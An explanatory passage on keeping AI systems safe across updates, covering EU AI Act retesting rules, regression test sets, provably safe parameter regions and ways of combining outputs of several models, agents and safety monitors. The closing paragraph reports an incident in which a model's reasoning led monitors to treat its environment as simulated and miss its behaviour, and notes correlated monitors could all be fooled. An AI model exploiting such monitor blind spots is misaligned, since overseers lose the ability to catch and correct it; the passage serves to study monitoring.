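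The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. These systems need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that its provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial. Under either set of rules, a lender or a device maker could see high churn from a change within an approved plan and low churn from an unapproved one.

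AI developers have often tied retesting to capability instead. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, for instance, called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. A routine retraining that left capability unchanged would not have triggered an assessment, even if the model began refusing different requests. After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic began testing models before each release on an exercise that has no permitted solution.

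*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes that companies building on such models keep a fixed set of important cases and past failures and rerun it whenever the model, the instructions or the underlying documents change. They would look for factual errors, weakened refusals and leaks of private data. A fixed set can't reveal new kinds of failure, so *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends adding fresh cases at each update and inspecting every case whose outcome changed, without assuming that the change was bad.

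*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can update hosted models without notice, so the lender could also run the fixed set every week. This would catch some of these updates, but only after borrowers had received answers from the new version.

A different approach is to prevent an update from breaking a safety requirement. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) searches for a region of parameter values around the current model in which a stated requirement provably holds. In the simplest version, each parameter may move within a set range. If retraining takes the parameters outside the region, the method moves them back to a nearby point inside it. The lender could require, for example, that the classifier miss at most 1% of letters from borrowers in danger. Such a limit is closer to what the lender wants than low churn is, and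 it would allow high churn as long as the misses stayed within it.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the new training data, but it covers only the stated requirement and letters of the kind used to calculate the region. It also has some probability of being wrong, because the lender has a finite sample of those letters. A small region limits how much the model can learn, and if the region contains only the current parameters, the model is safe by the stated requirement but can't improve.

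### Averaging text and actions

The lender can average scores and take votes on labels, such as the four outcomes for a hardship letter. But if the models write the replies, and one reply offers a three-month payment pause while another offers a lower interest rate, the lender can't average the two texts.

The lender could have the models vote on the offer and then have one of them write the letter. The vote would make the offer steadier, but the letter's tone, explanation and any careless remarks would still come from a single model. Alternatively, models with the same vocabulary can generate a single text by averaging their probabilities for each next token. This requires access to every model's probabilities, and a small change early in the text can still lead to a very different ending.

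Agents' actions are harder to combine because each action changes the situation for the next. Suppose several agents have to move a borrower's payment date. They could cancel the direct debit and set up a new one, or edit the existing one. If the majority favours cancelling at the first step and editing at the second, the system will try to edit a direct debit that no longer exists. The agents could replan after every action, but then a single changed vote early on could alter every later action. Voting on whole plans avoids mixing them, but two agents rarely write identical plans for a long task.

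Averaging is easier to apply to monitors, which score an agent's proposed actions and block those above a threshold. The threshold example also applies here, including its weakness when all the models change in the same way. Anthropic found that monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Averaging five such monitors might not help, since the same argument could mislead them all. In Anthropic's tests, its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.
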